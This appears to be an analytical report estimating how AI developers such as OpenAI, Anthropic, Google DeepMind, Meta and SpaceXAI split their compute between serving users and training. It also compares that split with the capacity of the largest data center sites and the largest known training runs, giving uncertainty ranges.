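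The last row of the table matters because of the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If 85% is Anthropic's gross margin on all its revenue, only about a quarter of its computing served customers in 2026, and R&D compute would have cost about $6.5 billion in six months, more than three times the 2025 rate. If 85% is the margin on one model or one group of customers, it is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

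Another approach is to estimate R&D compute and treat the remainder as serving. Anthropic's cloud spending grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. If R&D compute grew at that pace, it came to about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves $4.6 billion, or 52% of the total, for serving. If R&D compute had stayed at its 2025 average, serving could have taken up to 77%, but that is implausible for a company training several new models. In an analysis for investors, 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic sells 50% of its computing to customers this year, but this is a round number for a rough calculation, so it adds little evidence.

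These approaches suggest that around 45% of Anthropic's capacity serves users in 2026, though anything from 25% to 70% is possible. If total capacity was about 2 million H100e in the third quarter, the serving fleet was about 0.9 million H100e, with a range of 0.5 to 1.4 million. The central estimate is nearly twice the fleet at the end of 2025, mostly because total capacity grew. The change in share contributed very little.

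### Google DeepMind

Google divided its machine-learning compute about evenly between Cloud and internal use in 2025, but that split doesn't show how much of it served users. Cloud customers who rent Google's chips may use them to train models, as Anthropic does, and the internal half covers both research and consumer products.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 46 of every 100 units of Google's computing. Of these, 17 or 18 come from the Cloud half, for businesses' use of Gemini, and 28 or 29 come from the internal half. The Cloud portion is nearly all serving, so serving took at least 38% of DeepMind's compute if these estimates are right. The full serving share depends on how much of the internal portion ran the Gemini app and other consumer features. If that was 8 units, the share was about 55%, and if it was half of the internal portion, the share was close to 70%.

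SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's computing doesn't fit this account. Training would use 40 of the 50 internal units, leaving 10, or about 0.34 million H100e at the end of 2025, for advertising, search, maps, translation and consumer Gemini. Meta had roughly 0.8 million H100e left over for its recommendation systems, which support an advertising business no larger than Google's. Google may run its advertising models more efficiently, but they would have to be far more efficient to fit within those 10 units alongside the other services.

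The two figures might be compatible if SemiAnalysis measured training against a different total, such as Google's own TPUs without its Nvidia chips, or at a different date. Google may also count some of DeepMind's training in the Cloud half. If 40% is nevertheless right, and consumer Gemini used 5 of the remaining 10 units, DeepMind's total rises to about 62 units and its serving share falls to 36%.

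Research budgets provide a rough check. If Alphabet's $16.8 billion of shared AI research had bought as much chip capacity per dollar as OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D, DeepMind would have had about 0.77 million H100e for research, just under half of its 1.58 million. It probably had more, since Google's own chips are cheaper. This suggests a serving share somewhat below 50%, but the evidence is too weak to change the estimate, which already has a range of 30% to 70%.

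### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta runs models for more than three billion people, counting its recommendation systems, but far fewer people use its chatbots. For Meta, the table includes only Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the chatbots and had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The cost of serving ChatGPT's free users suggests a rough upper limit on what Meta's chatbots could need. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on those users in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues, enough to rent about 270,000 H100e for a year at $1.70 per H100e-hour. Spending rose during the year, and a full year at December's rate would rent about 400,000. Meta's assistant would need 40% of the laboratory's capacity if people used it as heavily as they use free ChatGPT. They probably use it much less, and Meta had little paid use to serve, so 15% seems more likely.

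Counting recommendation systems would increase Meta's serving fleet from 0.15 million H100e to about 0.75 million, if three-quarters of the 0.8 million H100e used for those systems were serving. But advertising pays for most of what Meta does, including its AI research, so the company would be reluctant to interrupt it for a training run.

The best evidence for SpaceXAI is that its parent company, SpaceX, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX probably wouldn't have done so if it had needed those chips for its own chatbot, Grok. This suggests that serving users took a small part of SpaceXAI's capacity, though we can't tell from the deal whether that part was 10% or 30%. The rented chips now count toward Anthropic's total, and Anthropic decides whether they serve users.

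### Microsoft and Amazon

Chips in Microsoft's and Amazon's data centers fall into three groups: those rented to developers and other customers, those running OpenAI's or Anthropic's models under the cloud company's own name, and those running the cloud company's other services. Chips in any group may be used to answer users' requests, but the company that decides how they are used differs by group.

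Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If about 70% were running, as at Google, 2.4 million were in use. OpenAI's payments suggest that it got most of its 1.74 million H100e from Microsoft, perhaps 1.5 million, although Microsoft had rented some of that capacity from smaller companies. OpenAI used about half of the 1.5 million for research.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models itself, for its Copilot assistants and for businesses that buy access through its Azure cloud. Counting the chips it uses for this, up to 0.43 million H100e, as "OpenAI compute" would raise the share that serves users from 50% to as much as 60%. There is less reason to count them now that OpenAI receives none of the revenue from these products. It received 20% until a renegotiation in April 2026. Microsoft would still have around half a million H100e for its other customers and its own models,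 or more if one counts rented chips.

When Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing, books all the revenue and gives them a share. Epoch AI uses this share to estimate how many chips are involved. The clouds reportedly take about half of the gross margin, which would be 20% to 40% of the revenue from these sales. They received $360 million in 2025. If that was 40% of the revenue, total sales through them were $0.9 billion, or about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If it was 20%, they were $1.8 billion, or two-fifths. Epoch AI favors a sales figure near the low end, which makes hosted models about 10% of Anthropic's compute, while the high end would make them 16%.

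About a quarter of Anthropic's serving fleet at the end of 2025, or 0.12 million H100e, handled requests that came through another company's service. Anthropic may not have been able to move those chips to other work. Without them, its serving fleet was about 0.36 million H100e.

Anthropic was also Amazon's largest customer for Trainium chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equal to about 0.9 million H100e, and Anthropic probably had access to 58% of them. Amazon owned a total of 2.5 million H100e. If 70% were running, subtracting Anthropic's Trainium chips leaves a little over a million. That remainder includes the capacity used by other cloud customers, Amazon's own products and the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon, but there is no good basis for dividing it among them.

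### Why spending is an imperfect guide

All the shares based on accounts measure spending, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing under different contracts. Anthropic's third quarter is the clearest example. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the company, its short-term rentals cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. Those rentals made up 51% of the quarter's compute spending but, at the prices estimated earlier, only 24% to 28% of the chips. If Anthropic had used them only for serving users and the rest of its capacity for research, serving's share of spending would have been about twice its share of the chips.

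The share of spending can also understate the share of capacity that serves users. OpenAI serves high-volume work on cheaper hardware than it uses for training. If its serving chips cost 20% less per H100e and it split spending evenly between serving and training, 56% of its H100e would be in the serving fleet.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much serving a company does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Requests therefore grew faster than revenue, which rose 47%, and the gross margin may have fallen even if each request cost no more to serve.

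Free users are the largest accounting problem at OpenAI. Serving them took nearly half of its inference spending in 2025, and a company can reasonably count that cost as marketing, as OpenAI may have done. It reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for all of 2024, but an earlier report had put the 2024 total at only $300 million. Sevilla and colleagues think the larger figures include computing for free users. Counting only the $4.5 billion for paying users would put OpenAI's serving share at 28%, about half the real figure.

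Companies count reinforcement learning rollouts as R&D, although generating them is inference. The computing used for rollouts isn't part of the serving fleet, since no user receives the output, but it means that inference takes up a larger share of a developer's computing than serving does.

The split between serving users and other work also isn't fixed. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, according to Forlini. With such a system, a chip could serve users in the afternoon and run experiments at night. The rent is the same either way, and the share counted as a serving cost depends on the accounting rule used to divide it.

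### Why the split might be close to even

Ege Erdil's *Optimally allocating compute between inference and training* (2024), published by Epoch AI, gives a theoretical reason to expect developers to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. A developer can reach a given level of quality by training a small model for longer, which takes more compute at the start but less for each answer. It can also train less and use more compute on each answer, for example by having the model reason at greater length.

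Suppose doubling the training compute halves the compute needed per answer at the same quality. A company that spends $9 billion on training and $1 billion on inference could cut training to $3 billion and raise inference to $3 billion. It would get the same quality for $6 billion instead of $10 billion. No other split is cheaper, and a company that started with too much inference would save money by shifting spending to training.

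More generally, let T be the cost of training, i the cost of one answer and N the number of answers, and suppose that quality stays the same as long as Tᵃ × iᵇ does. The total cost, T + N × i, is then lowest when

T ÷ (N × i) = a ÷ b

The best split between training and inference compute depends on how much extra training reduces the compute needed per answer, not on the number of answers. When a and b are equal, a company with a hundred times as many requests should use ten times as much compute for both training and inference. If ten times the training compute cuts the compute per answer to a third, inference should take 68% of the total. If it cuts that to a thirtieth, inference should take 40%.

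The figures for the two developers with usable accounts are roughly what this predicts. Inference rose from 26–35% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about 54% in 2025, and was about 40% of Anthropic's in 2025. Two smaller companies spent far less than half on inference. In the accounts Epoch AI compared, the share was 21% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 5% at Z.ai in the first half. Both release models that anyone can download, so other companies pay for much of the inference, and both were spending heavily on research before they had many paying customers.

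This is a weak test, though, because the answer depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million. Inference was 78% of combined spending on inference and those runs, but only 26% of combined spending on inference and all R&D. The broader comparison seems fairer, since experiments also help make models better or cheaper to run. But much of that research will benefit models that don't exist yet, and the theory has no rule for allocating its cost.

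Growth also lowers the share of spending that goes to serving users, because developers pay for research before they serve the resulting model. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on developing and serving each model, development comes half a year earlier, and total spending grows 2.4-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025. At any given time, the company would spend about 1.5 times as much on R&D as on serving, so serving would get 39% of the total. That is almost exactly Anthropic's share for 2025, though Anthropic was growing slightly faster. OpenAI's share was higher, perhaps because it had so many free users. If growth slows, the serving share should rise towards half, and 22V Research expects Anthropic to sell a larger part of its computing once demand for frontier training stabilizes.

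The theory is most useful for DeepMind, which has many users but no published split. It supports a central estimate near 50% there. It is a poor guide to Meta and SpaceXAI. Both bought computing on the scale of the leading developers before their chatbots were used as much as those developers' chatbots, so there is little reason to think they had reached the cheapest balance.

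## The largest training sites and the largest known runs

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they can link for one training run. The closest public measure is the capacity of the largest data center sites, which outsiders can estimate from satellite images, permits and company statements. These sites have grown quickly, but most of the largest known runs used far less computing than the largest sites at the time could have supplied.

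### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

Nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Satellite images show the number of cooling units, the number of fans on each and the fans' diameter. Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit of that size can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units, then subtracts the heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power.

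One building at Google's Omaha site, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit converts to about 212 MW. The method can fail badly if the equipment is misidentified. Epoch AI once got an implausible 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Wisconsin site by treating air-cooled condensers as evaporative cooling towers. The model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

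Air-quality permits provide a second estimate. A data center normally needs one because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough generators to cover peak demand, though the largest sites increasingly have less backup than that. Drones can help show whether a finished building is in use. At Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio, infrared video from August 31 showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents in one group. About 69% of the neighbouring power plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.

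Published chip counts give the most reliable estimates. SpaceX's filing for its share sale describes the first group of chips at its Colossus 2 site as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of computing power. At 2.53 H100e each, the chips provide 278,000 H100e. Adding 14% for other computing equipment brings the power to 239 MW, the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. For sites without a published chip count, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the site's power and infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

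About 80% of the IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 700 MW means roughly 500 to 980 MW. For record-holding sites, which Epoch AI studies more closely, it expects its computing capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3 and its opening dates to be within three months, 80% of the time. For other sites, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. Where better evidence was available, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using that evidence, so errors at new sites are probably larger.

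### The largest sites in late November 2026

The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks had about 4.9 million H100e between them.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | Capacity (H100e) | Latest addition (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor and others | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 363,000 since August |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 255,000 around November 1 |
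| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 132,000 around October 19 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 234,000 around November 30 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 381,000 in June |

Some of this capacity is counted because its forecast opening date has arrived. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites Oracle's statement in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. It estimates the date for the last two from their appearance in March, when Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. For the newest buildings at Amazon's Indiana site, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses a rule of thumb that a building opens five months after its roof is complete, and adds four months because the cooling equipment wasn't ready. The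 date for the latest addition at Prometheus is based on the published schedules of two gas power plants.

If all three additions were late, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e, New Carlisle 686,000 and Prometheus 536,000. Fairwater Atlanta would then be second, with the 769,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates it has had since June. The order of the sites below Colossus 2 is therefore uncertain. The records can also lag behind events. Epoch AI added Abilene's fifth and sixth buildings on October 28, seven weeks after Oracle's statement, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

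Colossus 2's lead is more secure. SpaceX's filing accounts for 440,000 chips there, or 1.11 million H100e, which Epoch AI believes were running by mid-June. The increase since then is about half the expansion Epoch AI had projected for early 2027. Cleanview, which also tracks data centers, estimates that the site has roughly 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, instead puts New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. It predates the increase in the estimate for Colossus 2, and it ranks sites by power rather than computing capacity. Even on the older figures, Colossus 2 had about a third more H100e than New Carlisle, because its Nvidia chips do more computing per megawatt than Amazon's.

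Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's operating AI capacity (90% range 30% to 79%), so a larger site could be missing from the list. This is unlikely because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, but its coverage is weaker outside the United States. The Chinese sites it has found are much smaller than Colossus 2. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

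### How quickly the record has grown

The largest site now has almost 15 times the capacity of the largest one in September 2024.

| Date | Largest known site | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
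| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the records since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because the fit uses only ten data points, each of them uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates at random, the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

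That analysis listed Prometheus as the largest site in late February 2026, at 490,000 H100e, and again in May, at 760,000. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate to 419,000 for January through August, so Prometheus was probably never the largest site. The correction hardly affects the trend, which is a doubling every 6.9 months, from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in late November 2026.

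The record for IT power at one site has grown more slowly than computing capacity, doubling every ten months (2.3-fold a year). More efficient chips account for the difference.

### Sites planned for 2027 and 2028

Several much larger sites are under construction. The table uses Epoch AI's pages on *QTS Cedar Rapids*, *Meta Hyperion*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, along with the pages already mentioned.

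| Site | Likely user | IT power | Capacity (H100e) | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and its tenants | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | Early 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Possibly Meta | 1,133 MW | 2.3 million | Late 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | Early 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | Spring 2028 |
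| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | OpenAI | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | Late 2028 |

On these projections, growth will slow in 2027. Epoch AI expected in June that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. If the record site capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 5 million H100e by January 2028, somewhat more than Hyperion is due to have.

The capacities in the table depend heavily on which chips the owners install. Hyperion's projection assumes about 2,500 H100e per megawatt, twice the figure for Colossus 2, so it depends on chips newer than today's. In October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, mainly because it now expects fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there and more of the older B300s.

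Earlier forecasts were more accurate on size than on timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which is close to the current estimate. It also predicted that Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July, but Abilene reached it about four months later. It predicted that Fairwater Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, and the projected date is now at least seven months after that.

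Plans for individual sites also change. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW project, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Why a site is larger than the cluster on it

Several companies may share a site. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, ran reinforcement learning for its Composer model at Colossus 2, and the developer Reflection AI began renting chips there in June. Anthropic and Google rent more. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are at Colossus 2, and Anthropic uses about 220,000 H100e there, roughly 1 million H100e remain for SpaceXAI and the smaller tenants. That would fall to about 0.6 million once SpaceX delivers everything Anthropic has agreed to rent, unless the site grows before then.

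A site's buildings may also lack the network links that a single run requires. Prometheus consists of tents, rented data centers and Meta's own buildings along the full length of a business park. SpaceX's filing describes the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 as separate clusters of 110,000 each. Each cluster provides about 278,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the site's current capacity, though SpaceX may have linked them since.

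In September 2025, SemiAnalysis still considered Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster that could work as a single unit, excluding Google, which trains across several data centers. The passage, reproduced in OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, gives Colossus 1 about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s, or 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle already had 300,000 H100e, so SemiAnalysis either had a lower figure for New Carlisle or did not count it as one cluster.

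Many of the chips at these sites also serve users. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states, about half of them at New Carlisle. Some of the project's chips reportedly switch to training at night. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's two Fairwater sites support its Copilot assistants, OpenAI's work, and its own model development.

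A site's capacity is an upper limit on the size of a cluster there, but a training run can be larger because a developer can link several sites. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites with a dedicated network so that it can train models across them. The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites together had about 1.2 million H100e in November, more than Abilene.

Google's capacity is especially easy to underestimate by looking at single sites. In mid-2026, its largest known site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e, but its three sites in and around Columbus, Ohio, had about 520,000 in total.

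It isn't clear how often developers train across sites at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained on multiple clusters. In a June 2026 analysis, however, Epoch AI described training across campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. The clusters used for those two models may have been close together.

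### The largest known runs

The table shows the three largest training runs with published estimates, and two smaller ones for comparison. The FLOP figures are Epoch AI's, as reproduced in *Power & grid demand*. The last column gives the number of H100e that could do the same work in 90 days at 30% utilization. At 15%, it would take twice as many.

| Model (all 2025) | Developer | Estimated FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days |
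|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 110,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4 × 10²⁶ | 86,000 |
| Grok 3 | SpaceXAI | 3 × 10²⁶ | 68,000 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | 5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |

Estimates like these can be rough. When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from benchmark scores.

Behemoth is the clearest case of a developer using part of its capacity. Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs at a time when the company had a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 20% utilization, those 32,000 chips would take about 46 days to perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole cluster could have performed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times as much, in 90 days at the same utilization.

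SpaceXAI came closest to using a record-sized site fully. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e from September 2024. Training Grok 3, released in February 2025, would have required about two-thirds of them for 90 days at 30% utilization. By that month the site had 200,000 H100e. Training Grok 4, released that July, would have taken the whole site 49 days at 30% utilization, or 98 days at 15%.

OpenAI's runs became smaller as its sites grew. In January 2025, just before GPT-4.5's release, the largest site Epoch AI lists for OpenAI was Microsoft's in Goodyear, Arizona, with 58,000 H100e. Training GPT-4.5 in 90 days would have required 86,000, so it makes sense that OpenAI used several clusters. By the time GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI had access to a site with about 150,000 H100e, but GPT-5 took about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5.

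The gap between sites and known runs then widened. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 30% utilization, the site's 388,000 H100e could have performed 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the total used to train Grok 4.

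One reason for the gap is that developers put much of their capacity into experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a large run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of a large run. It was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

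Another reason is that developers have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it also estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that pace from Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late November 2026. Completing such a run in 90 days at 30% utilization would take about a million H100e, or nearly all of Abilene's capacity. No direct evidence shows that anyone has done a run of that size.

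The only training compute figure for the largest models of 2026 is a guess. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, includes an argument that Anthropic's Mythos and a model known as Spud are plausibly the first models large enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The argument assumes that the best amount of training text is about 120 tokens per active parameter, where active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. A run with N active parameters then takes 6 × N × 120N FLOP, which equals 10²⁷ when N is about 1.2 trillion. This estimates what size of model would suit such a run, but not how much compute either developer used.

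A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 217,000 H100e for 90 days at 30% utilization, or 433,000 at 15%. New Carlisle had 471,000 by the end of 2025, so Anthropic could have done the run there if it had been able to use most of the site for training.

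## The serving fleet divided by the largest cluster, firm by firm

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's serving fleet was 2 to 3.5 times as large as the largest site where it could train. Anthropic's fleet was about as large as its largest such site, and SpaceXAI's was less than half the size of its largest. For Google and Meta, the ratio depends on what counts as one cluster and which services count as serving.

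The table gives each developer's fleet-to-cluster ratio on December 31, 2025, the latest date with reasonably good estimates of both fleets and sites. It uses whole sites in place of clusters, so the ratio is too low if only part of a site can work on one training run, and too high if the developer can link the site to others.

| Developer | Serving fleet (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Ratio | Approximate 90% range |
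|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using a site it probably shares | 0.87 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 388,000 | 2.2 | 1.4–3.6 |
| OpenAI, using its own largest site | 0.87 million | Abilene, 255,000 | 3.4 | 2.1–5.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.48 million | New Carlisle, 471,000 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 |
| Google DeepMind, one site | 0.79 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 3.8 | 1.7–8.5 |
| Google DeepMind, three nearby sites | 0.79 million | Columbus area, 437,000 | 1.8 | 0.8–4.1 |
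| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.15 million | Temple, 170,000 | 0.9 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Meta, with recommendation systems | 0.75 million | Temple, 170,000 | 4.4 | 1.8–11 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.12 million | Colossus 2, 278,000 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.9 |

The ranges combine the uncertainty in total capacity, serving share and site size. For OpenAI, total capacity could be off by a factor of 1.32 in either direction, and the serving share by 1.22. Epoch AI gives an error factor of 1.3 at the 80% level for record-holding sites, or about 1.4 at 90%. If the three errors are independent, the ratio could be off by a factor of 1.6. In the worst case, all three errors shift the ratio the same way, and it could be as low as 1 or as high as 5.

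The site error is larger for Google and Meta, whose sites Epoch AI has studied less, and smaller for SpaceXAI, which has published its chip counts. Abilene's error is the same as a record-holding site's because Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings matches Epoch AI's estimate of 103 MW per building.

The errors aren't fully independent, because a developer's total includes its largest site. A ratio of 0.6 for Anthropic would require something like a total of 0.84 million H100e with 0.61 million at New Carlisle, leaving 0.23 million everywhere else. But Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts 214,000 H100e at a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses, and Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips. So its ratio is unlikely to be as low as 0.6.

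Developers' ratios differ partly because some spread their chips more widely than others. Each ratio equals the developer's serving share divided by the fraction of its chips at its largest site. Fairwater Atlanta had 22% as much capacity as OpenAI used in total, while New Carlisle had 40% as much as Anthropic used. The serving shares were much closer, at 50% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic, so most of the gap between their ratios comes from OpenAI's chips being more widely spread.

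### OpenAI

The lower ratio for OpenAI, 2.2, is not quite a fair comparison. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Microsoft probably both use Fairwater Atlanta, so the ratio includes Microsoft's chips in the cluster but not in the fleet.

Counting only OpenAI's chips would make the comparison consistent. If Microsoft used more than a third of Fairwater Atlanta, OpenAI had less capacity there than at Abilene, and the ratio is 3.4. Another way is to count the whole Atlanta site and add the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips may have totaled 0.43 million H100e, which would bring the combined fleet to 1.3 million and the ratio to 3.4 again. But 0.43 million is a high estimate, and OpenAI probably can't reassign those chips.

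Small changes in the estimates matter less. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 H100e, which would make the lower ratio 2.4. Abilene's second building opened around December 24, but if it opened later, OpenAI's largest site after Atlanta would have been Microsoft's in Goodyear, Arizona, with about 210,000 H100e, and the higher ratio would be 4.1.

OpenAI's serving fleet was nearly as large as its four largest known sites combined. Those sites, Fairwater Atlanta, Abilene, Goodyear and a Microsoft site called Project Osmium, had about 1 million H100e in total.

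### Anthropic

Anthropic's ratio depends heavily on the date. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle grew from 300,000 to 471,000 H100e on about December 23, when four more buildings opened. It inferred that date from the appearance of the generators and the time since the roofs were finished, so the date could be wrong by months. If the buildings opened in January, the ratio on December 31 was 1.6.

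Other adjustments lower the ratio:

- SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the campus was expected to have more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year, while Epoch AI estimates about 700,000. A million chips would be 656,000 H100e, for a ratio of 0.7.
- Linking New Carlisle to the Mississippi site would create a cluster of 685,000 H100e, also for a ratio of 0.7.
- Leaving out the chips that serve Claude through other companies' services would reduce the fleet to 0.36 million H100e and the ratio to 0.8.

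Anthropic's largest site, New Carlisle, has only Trainium2 chips, while the company's fleet also includes Nvidia and Google chips, so comparing the two in H100e is only approximate.

### Google DeepMind

Google's largest known site at the end of 2025 was New Albany, near Columbus, Ohio, with about 210,000 H100e. Two other sites in the area, Columbus and Lancaster, had about 140,000 and 87,000. Treating all three as one cluster cuts DeepMind's ratio from 3.8 to 1.8. Epoch AI's data includes eleven Google sites running by then, with about 940,000 H100e in total, and linking all of them would cut the ratio to 0.8.

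Of these figures, 1.8 seems the most reasonable. Google is known to train across several data centers, so a single site's capacity probably understates what Google can use for one run. Linking sites across the country would be much harder than linking nearby ones. Still, Epoch AI's data doesn't record which sites have fast links to each other, so even treating the Ohio sites as one cluster is an assumption.

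DeepMind may not be able to use a whole Google site. It had about 46% of Google's running capacity. If it had only that share of each site, its ratio would be 8.2 for New Albany and 3.9 for the three Ohio sites.

Epoch AI may also have missed a larger Google site. The eleven sites held only 27% of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running. Epoch AI is fairly confident it has found the record-setting sites, but a Google site with 300,000 H100e would not have set a record in December 2025. If such a site existed, the single-site ratio would be 2.6.

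### Meta

Meta's ratio is 0.9 without recommendation systems and 4.4 with them. The range for the higher figure assumes that between 50% and 90% of the chips for recommendation systems were serving users and the rest were training new versions. The lower figure is more relevant to a training run because Meta would be reluctant to interrupt the systems that support its advertising.

Both ratios use the site in Temple, Texas, which opened in early December. Meta's best-documented single cluster was smaller, with 129,000 H100s. Meta (2025) says the company built it "in a matter of months" by emptying five production data centers. It is probably the cluster Meta had earlier described as having 100,000 H100s. Dividing by 129,000 instead gives ratios of 1.2 and 5.8.

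Prometheus could change the result more. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 92,000 H100e in mid-October and just over 400,000 in January. If the January chips were already running on December 31, Meta's ratios were 0.4 without recommendation systems and 1.8 with them. But those chips may not have formed a single cluster. Prometheus spans at least five buildings, and in September 2025 Meta was still adapting its software for training across distant data centers.

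### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's ratio is low because the company had few users for its size and kept most of its chips at two sites. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 provided 45% of the company's total capacity, so the ratio could not have exceeded 2.2 even if every chip had been serving users.

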